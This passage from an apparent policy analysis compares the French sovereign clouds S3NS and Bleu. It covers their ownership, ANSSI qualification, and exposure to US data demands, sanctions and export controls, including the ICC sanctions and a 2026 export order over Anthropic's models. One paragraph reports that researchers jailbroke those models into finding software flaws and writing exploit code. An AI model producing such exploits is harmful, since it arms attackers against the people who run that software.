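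Strubel confirmed to the inquiry that French teams can inspect and test each update and have access to the source code. This is better evidence than the company's own account, because he heads the agency that examined the service. But he also acknowledged that reading code does not reveal every vulnerability. About 50,000 software vulnerabilities are published worldwide each year, he said, and attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. S3NS therefore can't hold updates in quarantine for long without exposing its customers to attacks that the updates would prevent.

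Still, S3NS checks Google's updates more closely than most American software is checked in France. Strubel noted the irony that French ministries and companies check Microsoft's updates far less closely, and that these reach their computers almost automatically.

### Who owns and runs Bleu

Capgemini and Orange each hold 50% of Bleu's capital and voting rights. Both must agree to its budget, business plan and senior managers. Microsoft has no shares, no seat on the board and no say in these decisions. The European Commission established this in June 2023, when it assessed who would control Bleu before allowing Capgemini and Orange to create it.

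Bleu depends on a license from Microsoft to use Azure, and also sells Microsoft 365. The license is exclusive, so no other company may offer the same sovereign package to Bleu's customers. The Commission called the license indispensable to Bleu, but reasoned that Microsoft could not pressure Bleu by threatening not to renew it, because it would run for a long time. Its exact length is confidential.

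The Commission's reasoning settles who controls Bleu under competition law, but it is weaker evidence that Bleu would be independent in a crisis. The Commission relied on a term sheet, a summary of what the final contract was to contain. It asked whether Microsoft could influence Bleu for commercial reasons, and did not need to ask what would happen if the US government ordered Microsoft to stop supplying Bleu.

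More is public about who owns Bleu's hardware than about who owns S3NS's. Capgemini and Orange told the Commission that the cloud infrastructure would be in France and that Bleu would own, operate and manage it. The Commission's decision lists an exception for some assets but keeps their identity confidential, so an inspector could not assume that Bleu owned every building and server it used. Bleu employs its staff directly, although some of the first employees could come from Orange and Capgemini.

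Microsoft's license also limits whom Bleu may serve. According to the Commission, the eligible customers are French organizations that the state has designated as operators of vital importance or of essential services, such as power and water companies. Capgemini and Orange (2024) also listed the French state, public agencies, hospitals and regional authorities. An AI start-up that wanted to rent thousands of accelerators probably could not use Bleu, but S3NS offers its cloud to any public or private organization.

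### Bleu's long wait for qualification

In January 2024, Capgemini and Orange expected ANSSI to qualify Bleu in 2025. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later put the expected date in the first half of 2026. During 2026, Thinkproject, a software company and partner of Bleu, put it at the end of that year. Bleu had passed the first milestone in the process by the time of Thinkproject's estimate, but when Strubel testified in April, S3NS was the only cloud of this kind that ANSSI had qualified.

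Bleu opened for general use anyway. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported on October 22 that Bleu offered several dozen services and planned to have about a hundred by the end of the year. As of early December, ANSSI does not appear to have qualified Bleu.

The delay affects the customers Bleu's owners created it to serve. Strubel told the inquiry that operators of vital importance must use a SecNumCloud service for any critical system they place in the cloud. Without the qualification, Bleu can host their less sensitive systems but not their critical ones.

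Orange Business, part of Bleu's parent Orange, is moving 70% of its IT infrastructure to Bleu. Converge Digest reports that the company first assessed more than 400 applications and decided to keep critical data on Cloud Avenue, another Orange cloud. ANSSI has already qualified a version of Cloud Avenue, so Orange may have chosen it more because Bleu lacks that qualification than because it doubts Microsoft's software.

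### The two operators compared

| | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Thales has control; Google's stake is unpublished but capped at 24% | Capgemini 50%, Orange 50%, Microsoft none |
| Staff | Nearly 200 in France, all operations by S3NS employees | Bleu's own employees, some initially from its parents |
| Hardware | Owner not public | Bleu, except for some confidential assets |
| Customers | Any public or private organization | French public bodies and designated critical operators |
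| Updates from the licensor | Quarantine, automated analysis and testing before installation | No detailed public description |
| SecNumCloud | Qualified December 17, 2025 | Apparently not qualified by early December 2026 |
| If the licensor withdraws | ANSSI has accepted that S3NS meets the autonomy rule | ANSSI has not yet confirmed autonomy; the long license protects against non-renewal |

Microsoft owns no part of Bleu, which makes Bleu more independent of its licensor on paper than S3NS is, but ANSSI has tested S3NS's independence in practice and has yet to confirm Bleu's. The public can learn least about how Bleu handles Microsoft's updates. To obtain the qualification, Bleu must be able to inspect and reject whatever Microsoft sends, but it does not appear to have published an account like Vuillard's. The Commission's decision also omits the details of Microsoft's technical support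 as confidential.

If Google or Microsoft withdrew, the machines in France would keep running at first. Strubel testified that suppliers take no part in running a qualified service day to day and therefore cannot switch it off. But the service would stop receiving new versions and security fixes, and would become less secure the longer this lasted.

SecNumCloud also requires a provider to keep its software licenses valid for as long as it offers the service. If Google lawfully ended S3NS's license, S3NS might be able to keep the cloud running but still break ANSSI's rules. Customers can leave without penalty if a service loses its qualification. An operator's position would therefore depend on the license's termination terms, which a buyer of Bleu's services cannot learn from the Commission's published decision.

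### German counterparts

Two German services follow a similar model. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs Microsoft's technology for the public sector. Google Cloud Dedicated in Germany uses the approach Google developed with S3NS, running Google's software in a cloud separate from the company's worldwide one. Germany has no direct equivalent of SecNumCloud. Strubel told the inquiry that the German authorities had not chosen such a demanding certification, and the member of parliament questioning him described their approach as a scale with several levels of control. German buyers have to assess more for themselves than French buyers, who can look for a single certificate that covers ownership, staff and suppliers.

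### The objection that the technology is still American

In a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament described Bleu and S3NS as "hybrid" services that look French but still depend on American technology. The member argued that if ANSSI approved them, public bodies and companies would buy them believing their data was safe, which would deepen France's dependence on the American companies and slow the creation of a truly sovereign cloud.

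Strubel rejects the word "hybrid" because every SecNumCloud service uses some technology from outside Europe, such as operating systems, databases or virtualization software. No company fully masters every component of a cloud. In his view, where each component comes from matters less than who operates the service. A European company runs each qualified service, and its suppliers cannot access the data or take part in daily operations.

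Vuillard similarly replies that S3NS controls the operations, the location of the data and access to it, and that Google has helped it break its dependencies on the rest of Google's cloud. Vuillard also gives a commercial reason for the arrangement. American companies have led the market for fifteen years and invest several billion dollars a year, so it is very hard for European providers to catch up. Customers who rejected American technology often had to accept fewer features and slower progress.

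These replies answer the claim that Google or Microsoft controls the machines from day to day, but S3NS and Bleu still depend on the two companies for future software. Strubel conceded that a long interruption of updates would be a major problem for any cloud, because security declines quickly without them. Some clouds would still be harder to separate from American software than others. A French provider that uses an American database might replace it with another, whereas S3NS would have to replace almost its entire cloud.

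Strubel also argued against measuring sovereignty only by the share of European components. A service might score well and remain fully exposed to foreign law, because that exposure counts for only a small part of the score. Strubel would use a certificate to establish whether a service is protected from foreign law, and a score to measure how much it depends on its suppliers. By that reasoning, S3NS could earn the certificate and still score badly on dependence.

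The politician's fear about the market is harder to answer. ANSSI is not in charge of industrial policy, and Strubel agreed that Europe should continue to build alternatives. But he saw a benefit in Europeans learning to run American technology themselves, because they then better understand how it works and where it might fail. A French engineer who has spent years testing Google's updates would know a good deal about building a replacement, if someone funded it.

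## Can US authorities still obtain data held in these clouds?

American authorities can probably still obtain data from the clouds that Microsoft and Amazon own, but they would have much more trouble with S3NS and Bleu. Under US law, access depends mainly on which company controls the data, and much less on the country where the server is located.

### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for an email account that they linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin. Its employees could have retrieved them from the United States, but the company refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not cover data in Ireland. The first court sided with the government, but an appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. It found no sign that Congress had meant the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant,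 to apply abroad.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but dismissed it as moot after Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month. The act added section 2713 to title 18 of the US Code, which requires a provider to preserve or disclose customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire argue in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* that Congress mainly confirmed a power courts had already recognized. In the early 1980s, prosecutors served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign secrecy laws forbade it to produce them, but the courts gave more weight to the American interest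 in tracing drug money and held the bank in contempt.

To obtain the contents of a customer's files, US investigators normally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. A subpoena, or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant, can be enough for records such as names and payment details. The CLOUD Act does not give investigators direct access to European servers. The Stored Communications Act covers files that customers upload to a cloud and files that the cloud's computers create from those uploads, so it probably covers both training data and the AI models trained on it.

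### Jurisdiction over the company

A court can enforce an order only against a company under its jurisdiction. American courts have general jurisdiction over Microsoft, Amazon and Google because these companies have their headquarters in the United States. This means the courts can hear any kind of claim against them.

US courts more often have specific jurisdiction over a foreign company, meaning they can hear only disputes connected with what the company does in the United States. In *Plixer v. Scrutinizer* (2018), a federal appeals court found such jurisdiction over a German software company that had no American office but had gained 156 American customers through its website. In an opinion for the German interior ministry, legal scholars at the University of Cologne conclude that a European cloud provider might come under US jurisdiction merely by offering its service to American customers,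 if the case concerned that service.

Owning an American subsidiary is usually not enough to give US courts general jurisdiction over a foreign company. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a California court could not hear claims against the German carmaker over events in Argentina, even though a Daimler subsidiary sold cars in California. A branch, such as the Bank of Nova Scotia's, is a stronger link because it is part of the foreign company itself.

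AWS tells its customers that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, not only those headquartered there. This claim helps Amazon commercially because it makes European competitors look exposed too. The claim is correct for a company that operates directly in the United States, but under *Daimler*, having a subsidiary there does not automatically give American courts jurisdiction over its European parent.

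### Control over the data

Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control" in the CLOUD Act. The phrase comes from the rules on evidence in American lawsuits, and courts disagree about what counts as control. Some require that a company have a legal right to obtain the documents, while others also accept a practical ability to do so.

*In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) shows how much the choice can matter. The plaintiffs wanted the American firm in the Coopers & Lybrand accounting network to produce documents held by the network's Swiss firm, which was legally separate. The appeals court for the western states refused to order this because the American firm had no legal right to demand the documents, even if the Swiss firm might have sent them on request.

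Federal judges in New York often apply the practical test. In *In re NTL* (2007), a company had left its records with a former affiliate after a restructuring. The judge found that the company still controlled the records because an agreement entitled it to the documents it needed, and in practice it could get them by asking. A contract can therefore create control without ownership, so the terms between a licensor and its operator matter.

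Control is easier to show when a parent company owns all of a subsidiary's shares, because the parent can usually satisfy either test. In *United States v. Vetco* (1981), an appeals court made an American company produce its Swiss subsidiary's records for a tax investigation, even though the company warned that this could break Swiss criminal law. The Cologne scholars also cite a 1959 decision against First National City Bank, in which the court found that the bank had enough control over a branch's records if an officer could have them sent to the head office for business purposes. They expect courts to apply the same reasoning to subsidiaries and order American parents to instruct them to produce records.

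Hemmings and colleagues treat legal control and day-to-day control as two separate scales. They think courts would most likely require disclosure from a company with complete control of either kind, and from some companies with a good deal of both. Courts also tend to demand more from a party to the case, who has a reason to hide evidence, than from an outsider. A cloud provider that receives a warrant for a customer's data would normally be an outsider.

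### One warrant, four clouds

Suppose an engineer leaves an American AI company for a French power company. Prosecutors in California persuade a judge that the power company's new forecasting model probably contains stolen trade secrets, and obtain a warrant for the model file. No published American decision appears to apply the control tests to a European sovereign cloud, so any prediction of the outcome has to rely on the older cases.

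Microsoft is under US jurisdiction and runs its public cloud, so it has control of a file stored there under either test. Its promise to keep the file in Europe would not be a defense in an American court. A European employee might refuse to approve an American engineer's access, but the judge would hold Microsoft responsible for that refusal. Unless the customer alone holds the encryption key, Microsoft would have to produce the file or persuade the court to withdraw the order.

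In the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, German companies owned by Amazon hold the requested file. Amazon can instruct their directors, which would probably give it legal control of the file. It is less certain that Amazon could obtain the file in practice, because staff in the EU would have to retrieve it. A judge could order Amazon to tell the German directors to hand it over, and could fine Amazon if it didn't. The directors might refuse because disclosure would break European law, so an order could be valid in California and still not produce the file.

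Google is also under US jurisdiction, but it does not run S3NS or hold its customers' files. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, public affairs director for Google Cloud, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that Google has only an observer's seat at S3NS, without a vote or veto, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). US prosecutors would need a contract that gave Google access to customers' data, as in *NTL*, and the French qualification rules forbid such access. If part of a customer's file had been accidentally included in a fault report sent to Google, prosecutors could obtain a copy of that part from Google.

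Prosecutors might then turn to Thales, which controls S3NS and has a substantial American business, including the California cybersecurity company Imperva. A US court has jurisdiction over Imperva, but Imperva does not control S3NS. General jurisdiction over Thales itself is unlikely under *Daimler*, and specific jurisdiction would be hard to establish because a French power company's file has little to do with Thales's American sales. The prosecutors would have a stronger argument if S3NS sold the same service in the United States.

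For Bleu, the American company before the court would again be Microsoft. At the same hearing, Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified that Microsoft has no operational control over Bleu, whose services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Capgemini and Orange both do business in the United States. Even if a court had jurisdiction over one of them, that company holds exactly half the votes and cannot direct Bleu alone, so its legal right to a customer's file would be doubtful.

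| | Microsoft's public cloud | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company the court can reach | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
| Its legal right to the file | Yes | Probably, through ownership | Probably none | Probably none |
| Its practical ability to get it | Yes, unless only the customer has the key | Only through staff in the EU | Very little | Very little |
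| Exposure through European owners | None | None | Thales, if a court found jurisdiction | Capgemini or Orange, but each owns only half |
| Likely result | Microsoft must produce the file | Valid order, uncertain compliance | Order to Google fails | Order to Microsoft fails |

To obtain the file from any of these clouds, the prosecutors could also ask the French or German authorities for it under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A local court could then order the operator to produce it. This would take longer, but the operator would not have to break European law. French ownership therefore mostly changes how American prosecutors obtain evidence, by making them request it through France.

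### Foreign intelligence and section 702

Intelligence agencies can demand data without a criminal case. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify broad categories of information that the agencies could collect for up to a year. A secret court reviewed the procedures but did not approve individual targets. The government could then direct providers to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The agencies used this power on hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

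Foreign intelligence includes information about other countries that relates to US national security or foreign affairs. The University of Cologne scholars think a creative official could fit almost anything into this definition. A European defense company's AI model would probably fit easily.

Congress also widened the range of companies that must help. In 2022 the operator of a cloud data center challenged a directive, and the secret court agreed that it was not the kind of provider the law covered. Congress responded in 2024 by adding any service provider with access to equipment used to store or transmit communications, except for a few, such as hotels and restaurants. The new definition could include a landlord that rents space to a cloud company. For servers outside the United States, however, the Cologne scholars think the obligation still depends on whether an American company controls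 them, so Amazon and Microsoft are more exposed in their own clouds than in those run by a licensee.

Section 702 is no longer in force, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the provision expired automatically on June 12, 2026, but directives already issued remain binding until their own expiry dates. A provider that defies an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to comply can still be held in contempt. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the existing authorizations last until March 17, 2027.

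In late November, members of Congress were still arguing over whether to restore the law. They disagree mainly about whether to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, which would not protect a French customer. If Congress does not act, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. That would better protect an ordinary European company, but perhaps not one that a foreign government directs and controls, because such a company can itself count as a foreign power.

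American agencies also spy abroad without asking a provider, under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The Cologne scholars say the order imposes no duties on companies, although a 2025 report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, lists it alongside FISA and the CLOUD Act as a way to compel providers to disclose data. The scholars add that the National Security Agency has confirmed that it exploits weaknesses in telecommunications infrastructure. French ownership does not protect against this kind of collection, although good security might.

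### European laws against disclosure

A company that obeys a US order to disclose data may break European law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A provider may have another lawful ground for the transfer, but these grounds are narrow. An unlawful transfer can lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

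A model file may contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR would not protect it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, partly fills this gap. It requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may still comply with a foreign order if the order is specific and the foreign court can review objections and take European interests into account. An American warrant might meet these conditions, but a secret intelligence directive would be less likely to.

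France also has a blocking statute, a 1968 law that Parliament strengthened in 1980. It forbids people to give economic, industrial or technical documents to foreign authorities for use as evidence, except under a treaty. The maximum penalty for an individual is six months in prison and an €18,000 fine. Companies must report such requests to the government, which can advise them on whether the law applies.

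French courts have rarely punished anyone under this statute, and it has not deterred American courts. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not take away an American court's power to order disclosure, even if complying would break French law. The statute's exception for treaties matters more for an AI agreement, because a treaty that France joined could allow disclosures the statute otherwise forbids.

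Companies can also ask an American judge to withdraw an order out of comity, or respect for another country's laws. Congress created a special challenge of this kind in the CLOUD Act, but only where disclosure would violate the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. When the Cologne scholars wrote their opinion, only the United Kingdom and Australia had signed one. AWS is right that the Act recognizes challenges based on foreign law, but a provider could not use the Act's special challenge to contest an order because disclosure would violate EU law.

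A provider can still invoke an older form of comity. In a 1968 case against First National City Bank, the court weighed each state's interests, the hardship to the company, the place where it would have to act, its nationality and the chance of enforcing the order. The bank lost, partly because disclosure exposed it only to civil claims in Germany. A cloud provider facing a fine of 4% of its turnover would have a better argument about hardship, but an American judge would still have to accept it. Section 702 does not provide for a challenge based on foreign privacy law.

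European governments claim similar powers over data abroad. Hemmings and colleagues describe cases in which Belgian courts ordered Yahoo and Skype to produce evidence stored outside Belgium. De Bilbao pointed out at the French hearing that the EU's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence lets authorities in a member state order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored. These powers make it harder for Europeans to object to the American rule in principle, though they can still object to the lack of an agreement on when it applies.

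### What the companies admit and report

On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath before a French Senate inquiry. A senator asked him to guarantee that American authorities would never receive French citizens' data without French approval, and he could not. ActuIA reports that Microsoft's representatives acknowledged that the company must comply with a valid American order, even for data hosted in France. According to PPC Land, Carniaux added, citing Microsoft's transparency reports, that no European company had been affected in recent years.

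De Bilbao testified more narrowly in May 2026 that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, and that it systematically contests requests for customers' data. Both witnesses can be right, because Microsoft may be unable to promise that it will never hand over such data even if it has never had to.

Amazon publishes a figure that sounds equally reassuring. AWS reports that it has not disclosed any enterprise or government customer's content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting this statistic in 2020. This is good evidence that such disclosures are rare, but the figure is narrower than it first appears:

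- It counts content, so it leaves out account details, billing records and other information about customers.
- It covers enterprises and governments, and so leaves out individuals who use AWS.
- It leaves out a European customer's files if they were stored in the United States.
- It counts completed disclosures and does not show how many requests Amazon received or fought.

US law also allows companies to publish the number of national security orders they receive only in broad ranges. AWS does not explain how its reported figure of zero fits with these restrictions, so an outsider cannot use it to rule out secret orders. Amazon also could not count anything an intelligence agency took without the company's knowledge. Most of the period the figure covers came before the Brandenburg cloud opened.

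The University of Cologne scholars examined what the law allows, which disclosure statistics cannot show. They wrote their opinion in March 2025, according to a summary by datenrecht.ch, and it became public only after a freedom of information request. They conclude that American authorities can demand data from a German subsidiary if its US parent can make it hand the data over. The opinion carefully distinguishes jurisdiction from control, but one passage wrongly attributes the *Plixer* decision to the Supreme Court.

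Lawyers disagree more about how European customers should respond to this conclusion. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports that Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider think customers can still use Microsoft 365 in compliance with data protection law. They argue that an abstract risk of American access does not make a provider unreliable unless someone proves systematic violations of European law. A customer can accept this argument for ordinary office documents and still decide the risk is too high for a valuable AI model.

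### Does encryption defeat an order?

Encryption can defeat an order for readable files if the provider cannot obtain the key. AWS argues that it can answer a legal request only if it is technically able to. The Cologne scholars agree that a provider without a key would probably not have control of the readable data. The Stored Communications Act does not forbid encryption or require a particular method of storage.

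They nevertheless doubt that a provider could safely lock itself out of its customers' data. American courts can punish companies that fail to preserve evidence, and investigators can order a provider to preserve particular data. A provider that regularly receives such orders might face fines, or even criminal penalties, if it deliberately made compliance impossible. The risk is serious for a provider that deletes a key after receiving an order. The argument is weaker when the customer encrypted the file before uploading it, because the provider never had readable evidence to preserve. Prosecutors would then have to get the key from the customer, and a customer such as a French power company might be outside their jurisdiction.

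The protection also depends on which service holds the file. AWS gives examples of services that its own operators cannot see into, but they do not include S3, the storage service where a customer would ordinarily keep a large model file. A cautious customer would therefore encrypt the file separately.

To protect a running model, the customer has to rely on Nitro or confidential computing, and the provider still writes or installs much of the software. A government could try to force the provider to change that software. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled how far such an order could go.

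Encryption also does not hide billing records. If the power company used a thousand accelerators for three months, an American provider might have to disclose the charge even if it could not read the model. For an agreement that limits large training runs, that charge could be more useful evidence than the model.

### Data, inventories and buildings

The CLOUD Act covers customers' communications and the records about them, but not a provider's other business data, such as its inventory of accelerators. Investigators who wanted Amazon's inventory for Brandenburg would need another power, such as a grand jury subpoena in a criminal case, and would again have to show that Amazon controlled the document. Amazon's right as the owner to ask the German companies for information would help the investigators. They would find it harder to get the S3NS inventory from Google because Google, as a licensor,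 has no comparable right.

None of these powers allows American officials to enter a data center in Europe. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. A California judge can fine Amazon until it produces a document, but cannot authorize the FBI to enter a server hall in Brandenburg.

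## Can the United States cut these clouds off?

The US government could probably stop American companies from supplying any of these clouds, including S3NS and Bleu. French ownership protects them less against a cutoff than against an order to hand over data. Prosecutors seeking a customer's file through Google would have to show that Google controls what S3NS holds, but the government could stop Google's updates just by forbidding Google to send them, without anyone in France cooperating.

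The executive branch can also impose sanctions or export controls more quickly than investigators can get a customer's files, because it doesn't have to go to court, while investigators need a judge's warrant. A company that objects normally has to comply first and sue afterward.

### Sanctions

Sanctions bar US persons from dealing with named parties. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main list of these parties. US persons generally include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, anyone in the United States, and companies organized under US law.

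If the United States sanctioned a French laboratory, Microsoft would have to close the laboratory's account but could still serve other customers. Sanctions on the company that runs a cloud would do far more damage. OFAC treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it. Sanctions on Thales would therefore almost certainly extend to S3NS, and sanctions on either Orange or Capgemini alone would block Bleu, because each owns exactly half of it.

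Amazon's German companies are in a different position because a company incorporated in Germany usually does not count as a US person, even if Americans own it. Some sanctions programs, such as those on Cuba and Iran, also cover foreign subsidiaries. Even under the other programs, neither the American parent nor any US citizen working for the subsidiary in Germany could help it serve a sanctioned customer. The German companies would have to serve that customer without American software updates or advice, and against their owner's interests.

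However, a 1996 regulation known as the EU blocking statute forbids companies in the EU to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists, mainly American measures against Cuba and Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland terminated the phone and internet contracts of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bank could challenge the termination, but that judges also had to consider the losses Telekom might suffer by keeping the bank as a customer. Telekom's group earned about half its revenue in the United States. Thales, Orange and Capgemini also have American business to lose, so they might drop a sanctioned customer even if no US order applied to them directly.

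### Export controls

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information, and can still apply after a sale. The Commerce Department may require a license to ship an American product abroad, to send it on to a third country, or to pass it to a new user in the same country. If the rules covered a particular accelerator, S3NS could need American permission to sell it to another French company.

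S3NS would not normally need permission to keep running a chip it had received lawfully. But each spare part, software update or piece of technical advice from America is a new export. Commerce can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, and suppliers in every country then need a license to send that company anything the rules cover.

Chips are a complicated case because most AI accelerators are made in Taiwan, and one that Nvidia ships from there to France may never enter the United States. The Commerce Department claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology, but it has aimed its rules for advanced chips mainly at China and other restricted countries. It might have to widen those rules to cover a shipment to France. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions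 for close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Commerce has already cut off one large user of Google's software. In May 2019 it put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on the Entity List, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. A temporary license allowed updates to existing phones until August 2020. Huawei could still use the open-source core of Android because export rules generally do not cover published software. It later developed its own operating system. S3NS would find a cutoff harder to work around because much of Google's cloud software is not public.

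| US measure | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS and Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a customer | Amazon and its American staff must stop serving the customer | The French operator may continue, but without American help and at some risk of sanctions itself |
| Sanctions on the operator or its European owners | Unlikely to be needed, because the government can give orders to Amazon | Google or Microsoft must stop all supplies |
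| Export controls on software and advice | Stop updates and help from Amazon's global teams | Stop updates and help from Google or Microsoft |
| Export controls on chips | Stop new accelerators and spare parts, if the rules cover them | The same |

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press (AP) on May 15, in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Court staff said Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to the AP's request for comment.

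Microsoft later told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated this denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial is consistent with the Associated Press report, because one official can lose an account while the rest of the institution keeps its service, but it doesn't settle who switched the account off.

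Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice president, told British members of parliament on February 10, 2026, that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's service (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft then apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to The Register's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Whoever closed the account, the sanction on Khan was enough to end his use of an American service in the Netherlands.

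Milward also argued that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut off its customers. But sanctions, whether American or European, leave a company little choice. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the EU sanctioned Nayara over its Russian shareholder. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara sued.

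The ICC decided to replace its Microsoft software with openDesk, an open-source office package, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. The court had many other ties to American technology. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) pointed out that the court's three main partners in Project Harmony, a program to modernize how it handles evidence, were Microsoft and two companies closely connected with Microsoft.

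The US administration, which had vowed to dismantle the International Criminal Court, sanctioned the court itself on October 9, 2026. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reported that American companies had six months to wind down their business with it. But OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) also announced a license for certain transactions involving telecommunications and enterprise software. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), citing a Dutch newspaper, reported that American companies could keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, with no end date. OFAC can revoke such a license at any time.

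European suppliers may be more cautious than the license requires. In September, when the sanctions were still in preparation, *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews, reported that the Dutch cloud provider ProcoliX had given up its contracts with the court. If the report is right, ProcoliX withdrew before Washington had acted.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

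Export controls had a much wider effect in June 2026. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

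The government was worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes reports that researchers had gotten the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were minor and that rival models had the same weakness, according to the German broadcaster DW.

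Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring a license for particular sales, such as chipmaking equipment to a Chinese buyer. Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner. Other government departments did not review it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that no such review was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

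The letter's legal theory may be its most important part for cloud providers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer does not receive the software itself. A company in Paris could therefore use a program on a server in Virginia without a license. But in the Anthropic letter, Commerce treated access to a model as something it could license. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that authority. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

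The Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5 on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day, according to DW.

The European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the users who lost access. The EU then had to negotiate with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects, according to a report carried by Grenada Chronicle. The Commission had proposed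 its cloud law, which includes tests of exposure to foreign sanctions, nine days before users lost access. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says the Commission treated the episode as vindication of its strategy.

A similar order against a cloud could do more harm. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* notes that European administrations depend more deeply on American cloud services than on American AI models. Anthropic could disable its models within hours because it controlled access to them. But Google does not run S3NS, so the same order would stop Google's updates and leave the service working.

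### How long could each cloud keep running?

Microsoft's public cloud has the least protection, because the company runs it as part of one worldwide service and could close accounts immediately. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts and had committed in its contracts to support customers. Milward added that Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's software on a customer's own site, can do certain kinds of work while disconnected "over a period of time", but did not say how long.

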